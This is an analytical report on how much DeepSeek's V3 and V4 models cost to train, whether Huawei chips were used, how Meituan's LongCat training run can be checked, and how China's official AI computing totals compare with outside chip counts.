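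The best argument that DeepSeek hid some compute is that V3 clearly beats Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI attributes this to several design features that DeepSeek had developed and published but Llama lacks, and perhaps to better data. Other researchers can test the effect of those features by training small models with and without them. V3's design also explains much of its low price. Zhao and colleagues calculated that Llama's largest version, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, needs almost ten times as many operations per token as V3.

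DeepSeek would have had to understate its token count enormously to hide that V3 cost as much as the big American models. At the reported efficiency, a final run costing about $50 million would have required around 140 trillion tokens, several times more than any developer had reported using at the time. An understatement by a factor of two is much harder to rule out.

### The billions in servers

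Patel and colleagues gave the largest estimates in the dispute: about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers and another $944 million to operate them. They believed that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and the weaker versions for China. About 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had many H20s on order. It shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two firms used them for trading, research and serving models as well as training.

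The $1.6 billion often cited against DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the price of a fleet of machines, whereas the $5.6 million is the price of using a few of them for two months. The two figures are compatible. With $944 million in operating costs added, the fleet costs about $51,000 per chip. If those operating costs cover four years and the chips are always busy, that is $1.45 per GPU-hour, and V3's 2.788 million hours would cost $4.0 million. If the chips are idle half the time, the rate doubles to $2.90 and the total to $8.1 million. DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour is between these two rates.

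Patel and colleagues' main objection is to using the cost of the final run as a measure of what V3 cost to develop, and on this point they are right. They noted that one of V3's memory-saving techniques had taken a team several months to develop. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips, V3's final run used about 0.6% of their computing capacity for a year. If the company had used a tenth of that capacity on research for V3, the chip time would have been worth $88 million at the same $2 an hour. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real share, and finding out would take something like audited accounts.

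Patel and colleagues' chip estimate is less well supported than the GPU-hours it is often compared with. They introduced it with "we believe" and based it on their firm's own model of the chip industry, without naming a supplier or a purchase. They were more confident of a much lower number, that DeepSeek had invested over $500 million in chips. They also suggested that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for less than twelve days, which does not point to a larger stock, but this figure is also self-reported.

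Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in February 2025 that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of its final training run, a fraction of the total. Hassabis runs a competitor, but his credibility doesn't matter here because DeepSeek had written the same thing in December 2024. The objection corrects headlines that treated $5.6 million as the full cost, but it isn't evidence against the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported.

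### Training on rivals' outputs

Some critics argue that V3 was cheap because DeepSeek trained it on text written by OpenAI's models. Developers call this distillation, and OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its outputs to build competing models. Patel and colleagues wrote that part of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI, and the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the company of stealing intellectual property from American AI firms. Neither offered data that outsiders could use to measure how much of V3's training text came from OpenAI's models.

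DeepSeek responded in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied including such text on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. The denial covers only the base model, not the later training that turned it into an assistant.

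Distillation wouldn't make the GPU-hours false, because a chip does the same work on a token whoever wrote it. But it would make the cost weaker evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency. If V3 learned some of its skills from the answers of OpenAI's models, OpenAI had paid for part of V3's development, and a company with no stronger model to learn from might not be able to repeat the result for $5.6 million.

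### Banned chips

According to CTV News, American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the United States banned their sale to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The officials may have had intelligence that others lack, but they gave no number that anyone could check. Nvidia knows what it sold, though not necessarily what smugglers resold, and it had an interest in denying the story.

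The House Select Committee on the CCP alleged that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. That would be true even if DeepSeek had bought all its chips legally, because Nvidia could sell H800s to Chinese firms until the United States banned those exports too in 2023.

V3's design offers some evidence that DeepSeek built it for H800s. To comply with the export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues explained that they worked around this by avoiding a common method of splitting calculations across chips that needs fast links, and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. DeepSeek could still have done the final run on H100s, but that would hardly change the cost, because the two chips have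 the same peak speed for AI work. Even at $2.50 an hour, the reported GPU-hours would come to $7.0 million.

The number of chips DeepSeek owns is unconfirmed. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had designed the network for V3's training cluster to support up to 16,384 GPUs but connected just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". That describes one cluster, and DeepSeek has published no inventory of the others. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China don't show how many a single company has. V3's run needed only 2,048 chips, so DeepSeek could have done it with a stock of a few thousand or with the full 50,000.

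## How can outsiders check costs that developers leave out?

When a developer publishes no GPU-hours, outsiders can estimate the cost of the final run from the model's design. If the developer is publicly traded, outsiders can also read its accounts, which cover everything the company spends. The estimate is a rough minimum for the model's development cost and the company's total spending is a maximum, but the two can be far apart.

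### Estimating V4 from its design

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to V3, in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the design in as much detail as the V3 report did. But its account of the training runs lists only token counts and software settings, and omits GPU-hours, cost and chip type.

Outsiders can calculate training compute from just the number of active parameters and training tokens. The table gives the result in GPU-hours, assuming that V4 ran on H800s as efficiently as V3 did during pre-training.

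| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H800 GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |

V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute as V3, mostly because DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens. This part of the estimate is fairly solid if the token count is true. The GPU-hours are less certain, because V4's efficiency may have been higher or lower than V3's. DeepSeek had improved the software that lets chips calculate while data is in transit, and V4 sends each token to six experts instead of eight. But a new kind of connection between layers added 6.7% to the time of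 each processing stage, and a fix for unstable training slowed the run by about 20% whenever it was switched on. DeepSeek also sometimes had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat work, which the formula doesn't include. V4-Pro's run cost about $24 million if it was a third less efficient than V3's, and about $12 million if it was a third more efficient.

The estimate also leaves out post-training, which took only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3 but probably much more for V4. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and put each of them through reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. The report doesn't include enough information for outsiders to calculate what this cost.

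Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, reports that DeepSeek released a new version of Flash at the end of July with the same size and architecture. DeepSeek said the new version substantially outperformed the preview of Pro on several coding and agent tests, and the improvement came from additional post-training. The formula gives $4.0 million for both versions because it counts only pre-training, so it leaves out the cost of the additional post-training.

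### The $5.2 million rumour

A much lower figure for V4 circulated before its release. remio's *DeepSeek V4 Is Coming* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, put the training cost at around $5.2 million for a model with one trillion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and warned that no primary source had verified the cost. AI Newspaper Today's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) repeated the cost and specifications after the release, although the real V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Introl's *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance* estimated about $10 million for a model with 32 billion active parameters. None of the three websites named a source for its figure.

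The $5.2 million may be V3's cost relabelled. The rumoured active parameter count matches V3's, and pre-training a model with V3's active parameters, tokens and efficiency would cost $5.3 million.

The $5.2 million figure is almost certainly wrong for V4-Pro. At $2 per GPU-hour, it buys 2.6 million GPU-hours. To do 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each H800 would have had to average 1,040 trillion FLOP per second. That exceeds the chip's 16-bit peak and equals 52% of its 8-bit peak, whereas V3's training run reached 17% of the 8-bit peak. The price would be reasonable for Flash, but Flash has 284 billion parameters and the websites were describing a model with a trillion.

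### What "trained on Huawei chips" can mean

According to the Reuters reporter Baptista, Huawei said hours after V4's release that its Ascend chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training. Baptista added that DeepSeek had not said whether it trained V4 on Nvidia chips. AI Newspaper Today also wrote, much more broadly, that DeepSeek had trained V4 "on Huawei silicon". If that were true, an estimate in H800-hours would be a poor measure of the real cost, and American export controls would have failed in one of their aims.

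Other reports dropped some of these limits. A second Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), said Huawei's chips did some of the training of "the V4", without specifying Flash. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), in *Fortune*, attributed the claim to DeepSeek instead of Huawei and didn't limit it to part of the training. Quartz (2026) was more careful, noting that outsiders didn't know how DeepSeek had split the training between Huawei and Nvidia chips.

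The word "training" makes this kind of drift easy, because it covers several stages that demand different things from a chip.

| Stage | What the chips do | Public evidence of Huawei chips in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Process trillions of tokens and constantly exchange corrections to the parameters | None for V4 |
| Full fine-tuning | Update every parameter, but on far less text | A Shenzhen team did this to the finished V4-Pro |
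| Reinforcement learning and example-writing | Mostly run the model to produce answers | Plausible for V4, but unconfirmed |
| Serving users, which isn't training | Run the finished model | Huawei supports V4 on its Ascend systems |

Huawei's statement would be true even if its chips had only been used to generate practice answers for Flash's reinforcement learning. Cunningham also notes that Huawei never specified which stage of training its chips were used for. Huawei's other widely reported claim was that V4 was "fully adapted" to its machines. According to the South China Morning Post, that claim was about running the model, and leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

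*DeepSeek-V4* also contains some indirect evidence. DeepSeek tested one scheme for sending tokens to their experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the report lists speed gains only for running the model and for reinforcement learning. Its description of how DeepSeek made the training calculations exactly repeatable refers to the internal parts of Nvidia chips and to replacing an Nvidia software library. This suggests that DeepSeek developed much of its training software for Nvidia hardware, though it could have adapted the software later.

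DeepSeek's history with Ascend chips also suggests that Huawei chips did not pre-train V4. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites an earlier report that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for a planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek may try again with V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described a plan to make Huawei's newest chips the core training hardware and called this a possible extension of the partnership from running models to full training. That would hardly be an extension if Huawei chips had already pre-trained V4. However, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the V5 report to a single Chinese newspaper, STAR Market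 Daily, which cited unnamed industry sources.

DeepSeek has good reason to change suppliers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that the company can't buy the compute it needs, and predicts that it will rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. V4 was most likely pre-trained on Nvidia chips, with some of the later work done on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed either.

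### Post-training V4-Pro in Shenzhen

In June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that a group including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The group worked on the model after DeepSeek released it, so the announcement provides no evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4. Tom's Hardware complained that the announcement included no benchmarks, duration or measure of efficiency.

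*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a member of the group, supplies some of these. It reports that V4-Pro reached only 11.67% utilisation on 910C chips with the publicly available training recipe. The researchers found that communication between chips took up 52% of the time. They changed how they divided the model among the chips and rewrote the slowest pieces of low-level code, which raised utilisation to 34.22%.

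This is good evidence that Huawei chips can update every parameter of a very large model at a respectable speed. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, which requires a much larger cluster to run for weeks or months. The team's final fine-tuning stage used about 10,000 examples, whereas V4-Pro's pre-training used 33 trillion tokens.

The paper's utilisation figures also matter for cost estimates, because the same model on the same chips needs almost three times as many chip-hours at 11.67% utilisation as at 34.22%. An outsider who knows which Chinese chip a developer used, but not how well its engineers had tuned the software, could misjudge the cost by that factor.

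### The leaked investor remarks

In July 2026, DeepSeek raised money from outside institutions for the first time. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in a discussion he intended to be private, but a transcript spread online. According to Cunningham's account of the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he described as equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, the generation after the H100.

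Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused a planned follow-on funding round, and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. The pause suggests a real conversation leaked, but it doesn't confirm any sentence or number in the transcript. Liang was also trying to raise money, which gave him a reason to make DeepSeek's chip supply sound secure.

Cunningham tested whether the numbers were plausible. Four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is a reasonable ratio for serving users, where memory speed matters most. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 equals eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. By these ratios, 16,000 Huawei chips equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips for serving a model but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training one. A reader who took the 4,000 as training capacity would overestimate it at least twofold.

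The size of the fleet also fits DeepSeek's business. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day in practice. He puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion a day, which would leave capacity for the free chatbot and some post-training.

The same number of chips could in principle have pre-trained V4-Pro. Cunningham's assumptions for the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, imply that 16,000 of them would need about 62 days, or 42 to 184 days depending on utilisation and breakdowns. The number of chips therefore doesn't show where DeepSeek trained the model. But when DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said it expected Huawei's 950 systems to arrive at scale in the second half of the year. If most of Liang's 16,000 chips were 950s, they came too late to pre-train V4-Pro.

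### LongCat's 50,000 chips

Better evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Meituan disclosed the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, so Cunningham could estimate the training compute in the usual way.

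1. **Training compute.** LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses between 33 and 56 billion of them for each token, or about 48 billion on average. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or about 10^25 FLOP.
2. **Chip time.** Cunningham assumed a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910B and a utilisation of 30%. He also allowed for time lost to failures and restarts, and arrived at about 1.7 million accelerator-days (one accelerator-day is one chip running for a day).
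3. **Duration.** Across 50,000 chips, that is about 33 days.

Meituan's claim is feasible if the parameters are counted correctly. Counting all 1.6 trillion gives 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high, and someone who made that mistake might conclude that Meituan was lying.

The 33-day estimate is much less certain than the compute estimate. Cunningham took the 30% utilisation from Huawei's own report on a different model, trained on about 6,000 chips, and tried values from 40% to 75% for the share of time the cluster made progress. The run would take nearly twice as long at 40% as at 75%. If Meituan had reached only the 11.67% utilisation the Shenzhen team started with, the run would have taken about 85 days. Cunningham considers his 1.7 million accelerator-days consistent with Meituan's report, but Meituan didn't disclose the actual duration, utilisation or failure rate, so it's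 hard to use that agreement as a test.

Meituan didn't name the chip either, but it disclosed that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham concluded that this ruled out Huawei's 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, with 112 to 144. That left the 910B, with 64, or a comparable chip from another Chinese company.

The memory clue may not rule out the 910C. That chip consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and *SLAI T-Rex* gives its memory as 64 gigabytes per processor, half of Cunningham's figure. The Shenzhen team probably counted each half as a processor. If Meituan did the same, its description would fit the 910C as well as the 910B. Meituan's network also hints at the 910C. It grouped machines into units of up to 48, and if each machine holds eight chips, a full unit has 384, the same number as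 Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the 910C system that the Shenzhen team used.

Meituan's 50,000 processors might be 50,000 Ascend 910Bs or 25,000 Ascend 910Cs. The difference would have little effect on the estimate of training compute, but it could halve the number of chips, so anyone adding Meituan's cluster to a count of China's chips would need to know which type it uses.

Meituan reported that the whole LongCat training run took place on Chinese chips and that engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version. Outsiders can't yet confirm either claim, though the model's quality gives Meituan's account some weak support. Independent tests put LongCat at about the level of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so its performance doesn't suggest a hidden, much larger training run.

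LongCat's dollar cost is harder to estimate because Meituan published no hourly price for its chips. The 1.7 million accelerator-days are about 41 million chip-hours. On H800s at V3's efficiency, the same calculations would have taken about 8.2 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million, nearly the same as V4-Pro. LongCat would have cost the same only if Meituan's chips cost about 40 cents an hour.

The arithmetic becomes much less reliable when the token count is missing as well. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, disclosed that its Kimi K3 model uses 104 billion active parameters but didn't say how many tokens it was trained on. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the same as LongCat, and estimated about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used 20 trillion tokens, the simple formula would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it used 50 trillion, 3.1 × 10^25.

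### From the final run to the whole project

All of these estimates cover only the final run. To estimate the development cost, an outsider also needs to know what share of the developer's compute went into that run, which developers rarely disclose. Cunningham suggests that the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. Epoch AI similarly estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took a minority of the company's research compute in 2024.

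V4's two final runs would have cost about $20 million at V3's efficiency. If they were a fifth of the total, DeepSeek used about $100 million of chip time on the whole project, excluding staff costs. The total would be about $60 million if the share was a third, and about $200 million if it was a tenth. Cunningham gives no data for the one-fifth figure, so these totals are illustrations more than estimates. The share probably also differs between companies, since a developer with few chips has to be more selective about its experiments.

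Even a developer with perfect records would have trouble giving a single cost for one model. V4-Pro and V4-Flash share most of their design, so the experiments behind them served both, and some of what DeepSeek learned will go into V5. The share of that work counted in V4-Pro's cost is therefore partly a matter of convention.

### What audited accounts add

A company's accounts cover all of its spending, including costs that its technical reports leave out. An auditor, an outside accounting firm, checks a sample of that spending against invoices, contracts and bank records, and managers who falsify accounts can face prosecution. A developer risks much less by getting a number wrong in a technical report, so audited spending is better evidence than a figure in such a report, even though the company produces both.

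Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (which trades as Knowledge Atlas), listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Gordon reports. Listed companies have to disclose their finances, so both now publish accounts. MiniMax had earlier published a very low training cost of $0.53 million for its M1 model, but this covered only the reinforcement learning. Its accounts also have to include the costs of the base model, failed experiments and salaries.

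Outsiders can estimate the omitted costs by subtracting the estimated cost of final training runs from the computing spending in a company's accounts. Suppose a company reports spending $140 million on research computing in a year and releases four models. From the models' designs, an outsider estimates that their final training runs cost $20 million in total, or about 14% of that spending. The other $120 million went on experiments, failed runs, post-training and unreleased models.

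Outsiders can also use audited accounts to disprove a claim. If one of the four models had secretly cost $500 million to train that year, the company would have had to hide more than its entire research budget from its auditor. A hidden cost of $60 million would be much harder to rule out.

Accounts still leave out a lot of what outsiders want to know:

- **Spending per model.** The invented company spent an average of $50 million on each of its four models, but it might have spent $150 million on one and very little on the others.
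- **Timing.** A developer can train a model in one financial year and release it in the next, so a year's research spending doesn't match that year's releases.
- **Owned chips.** A company that buys $300 million of chips and expects them to last five years records about $60 million of expense each year. If it rented the same chips, the expense could look quite different.
- **Shared chips.** The same machines can train models at night and serve customers during the day, and the company decides how to divide the cost. A loss-making developer may prefer to call more of it research, because that makes the service it sells look more profitable.
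- **Computing from a parent or investor.** A parent company can provide chips cheaply or for free, in which case much of the cost appears in the parent's accounts or nowhere that outsiders can see.

DeepSeek and Meituan both have this last problem. DeepSeek has shared chips with its parent, High-Flyer, so even DeepSeek's full accounts might omit some of the computing. Alibaba and Tencent, which rent out computing power, were discussing investments in DeepSeek in April, according to BNN Bloomberg. If such a company became both an investor and a supplier, it could offer DeepSeek a price that nobody else pays. Meituan already publishes accounts, but they cover a large delivery business, and a $16 million training run would be too small to notice in them.

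Auditors don't check how many tokens a model trained on or whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei, so a company could have accurate accounts and still publish a false token count. For V4, outsiders can estimate a rough minimum cost from the design, but they have no public accounts to work out a maximum.

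## Does China's official computing total agree with outside counts?

China's official computing total roughly agrees with a detailed outside count. The official total for AI computing at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100 chips, and the outside count found the equivalent of about 1.8 million inside the country. The outside count is so uncertain that an official total 50% higher would also have been consistent with it. The comparison therefore makes a threefold exaggeration very unlikely, but it is too imprecise to detect one of 20 or 30%.

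### The official series

China's industry ministry (MIIT) and its National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, both publish totals for what they call intelligent computing, meaning computing for AI. The last column converts each total at the H100's ordinary FP16 peak.

| Date | AI computing (EFLOPS) | Published by | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | MIIT | 0.76 |
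| End of June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Both | 1.61 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration | 2.47 |

The first figure appears in People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). A vice-minister gave the second in a speech in August 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Officials announced the next three at press conferences, as reported in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026).

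The July figure has weaker support. Its source, Daily News' *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, is a short digest item that lists no references (a PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). The figure also fits badly with the ministry's June total, because a rise of 265 EFLOPS in one month would be almost three times the ministry's monthly growth of about 100 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. The two bodies may now be counting slightly different things. They still agreed closely in August 2025, when the data administration's head gave a total of 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

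The end-2025 figure is the best one to test because its numerical precision is public. Gao (2026) reported in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that the data administration's annual review put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS in FP16. The ministry gave the same number without a precision, so its series is presumably in FP16 too. Neither body said whether it used the doubled speeds that Nvidia lists for sparsity.

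### The older series

The target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 belongs to a different series, which covers all computing in data centres, including ordinary servers and supercomputers. According to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), that total was 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of AI computing. One quarter later, the ministry's figure for AI computing was 748 EFLOPS.

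China can't have installed seven times its existing AI capacity in three months. A change in the numerical precision used for the count could explain most of the jump. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, from the ministry's think tank CAICT, converted speeds to FP32 when calculating the world's AI computing. The glossary of MIIT's 2023 plan also suggests FP32, because it equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, or 0.2 EFLOPS each, while that machine's FP64 peak is about 0.1 EFLOPS.

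A chip's listed speed is higher at FP16 than at FP32, by a factor that varies widely between chips. An Nvidia A100 goes from 19.5 to 312 trillion operations per second, a factor of 16, and an H20 goes from 44 to 148, a factor of 3.4. For a mixture of such chips, switching from FP32 to FP16 could raise the total from 90 to 748 EFLOPS without adding any chips.

The two series are easy to confuse. People's Posts and Telecommunications News wrote that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of China's total computing power. That would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS and ordinary computing at about 1,390, seven times the figure in the older series a few months earlier. The 35% probably comes from the older series, where it was the target for 2025. Mixing the two series could also make China appear to have beaten its target fifteenfold, because 35% of 300 EFLOPS is 105 and the newer series reached 1,590.

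### How officials count

The figures start as forms that companies fill in. In April 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told the city's telecoms, data centre and cloud companies to take part in a national computing census (*上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知*, 2025). They had to report their computing capacity, number of chips, share of Chinese-made chips and how full their racks were, as of midnight on 31 March. The ministry's figure of 748 EFLOPS is for the same quarter, so it may have come from this census.

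The companies bear "first responsibility" for their data. The commission promised to trace errors and hold companies accountable, but its notice describes no inspections. The notice also forbids anyone to leak or sell the returns, so outsiders can't add them up to check the total.

For its own 2024 count, the ministry asked operators to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A hundred such racks have enough power for about 25 servers with eight H100s each, so a company or university with fewer than 200 H100s could fall outside the count.

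CAICT's work suggests that counting sites misses a lot of equipment. For the older series, the think tank used two methods. One adds up the capacity of data centres. The other uses six years of server shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Gartner, multiplying each year's shipments by the average speed of a server sold that year. For 2021, the site method gave 140 EFLOPS and the shipment method gave 202. For 2023, they gave 230 and 435, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025). The site total fell from 69% of the shipment total to 53% in two years. Some of the missing servers were probably in offices and small server rooms, and others may have been in warehouses, waiting to be installed.

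The government can observe part of the total more directly. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported that a new national system could monitor 857 EFLOPS by late December 2025, or 54% of the year-end total. Daily News reported that 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS could be monitored in July 2026, or 59%. The government therefore still seems to depend on what operators report for about 40% of the total, and monitoring a data centre doesn't necessarily mean checking what chips it contains.

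### Why the 6,000 ratio fails

The Star's April 2026 headline compared a low-precision total with the FP64 speeds of the few machines that China submits to the Top500. Its ratio implies that those machines total only about 0.31 EFLOPS, which is the peak FP64 speed of about 4,700 H100s. A single large AI data centre holds more chips than that.

The Star roughly converted the ministry's total to the Top500's standard and got 120 to 230 EFLOPS, which is probably too high as well. An H100's FP64 peak is about a fifteenth of its FP16 peak, and at that ratio 1,882 EFLOPS would become 127. But many of China's AI chips slow down much more at FP64. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second in FP16 and only about 1 trillion in FP64.

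The same method gives an equally odd result for the United States. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share is roughly 14 million H100e, or 13,900 EFLOPS in FP16. That is about 7,700 times the speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. These companies openly rent out much of that capacity, so the ratio is not evidence of a secret reserve.

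### Comparing the official total with chip sales

The official total for the end of 2025 converts to H100s as follows:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million

This conversion is unofficial and assumes ordinary FP16 speeds. Its result can be compared with ChinaTalk's supply-side count, which adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or made itself.

| Chips inside China | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
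|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total | 1.82 million | 1.15 to 3.0 million |

The range for the total adds the three low ends and the three high ends, which makes it too wide, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, a fairer range is about 1.4 to 2.7 million. The converted official figure of 1.6 million falls within both ranges. It is 12% below ChinaTalk's central estimate, but some shortfall is to be expected because ChinaTalk counts chips sold, including any that are broken or not yet installed.

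ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good idea of their sales. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China, and nine smaller manufacturers account for the rest. The range for Chinese-made chips is wide mainly because outsiders aren't sure how many H100s a Chinese chip is worth. The estimate for smuggled chips comes from a simulation and is by far the least certain of the three.

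The official total uses FP16 and ChinaTalk's uses 8-bit formats, but this makes little difference to the comparison. Most of these chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their speed relative to an H100 is about the same at either precision. For example, an A100 is worth 0.315 H100e both in ChinaTalk's figures and when its FP16 speed is divided by the H100's.

Sparsity could matter much more. Nvidia's data sheets list the doubled speeds, and operators might report those. About half of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is Nvidia chips. If operators had reported doubled speeds for all their Nvidia chips, the official 1,590 EFLOPS would represent only about 1.1 million H100e, slightly below the bottom of the wider range.

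Epoch AI's data on chip ownership gives a lower total because it covers less. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or just over 1 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e. That includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but leaves out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese manufacturers. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for both brings the total to about 1.7 million. The two sources' estimates are hardly independent, though, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for legal imports largely from Epoch AI.

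### Did China's computing power really double in six months?

The doubling of the ministry's total in the second half of 2025 is suspicious partly because growth was so slow in the quarter before. The total rose by only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025, then by 802 in the second half of the year. In 2026 it rose by 292 in the first quarter and 303 in the second.

The 802 EFLOPS are equal to about 810,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimates allow a rough check on whether that many new chips were available:

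- **Smuggled chips.** Its central estimate for the whole of 2025 is 312,000 H100e, so about 156,000 might have arrived in the second half.
- **Chinese chips.** If half of all the AI computing power China had ever made came out in those six months, which is a generous assumption, that adds 452,000.
- **Legal imports.** These added little, because sales of the H20 had stopped in April.

The total is about 608,000 H100e, or three quarters of the official increase. Chips bought earlier may explain some of the remaining 200,000. China had already bought H20s totalling 224,000 H100e, and some of them probably took months to install. Existing data centres that registered late could explain the rest.

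Local figures also point to real growth. Beijing added 38 EFLOPS of AI computing in 2025 to reach 60, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). In Guizhou province, total computing power nearly tripled to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90% of it for AI, China Daily (2026) reported. Local officials had reasons to exaggerate, but Guizhou also published its fixed-asset investment in computing facilities, which exceeded 22 billion yuan ($3.14 billion) in 2025. If the province added about 100 EFLOPS in FP16, it spent about $31,000 per H100e, close to the $32,000 per chip that Patel and colleagues' estimates imply for DeepSeek's servers. The comparison is rough because the money also paid for buildings, but Guizhou's reported growth is at least in proportion to its spending.

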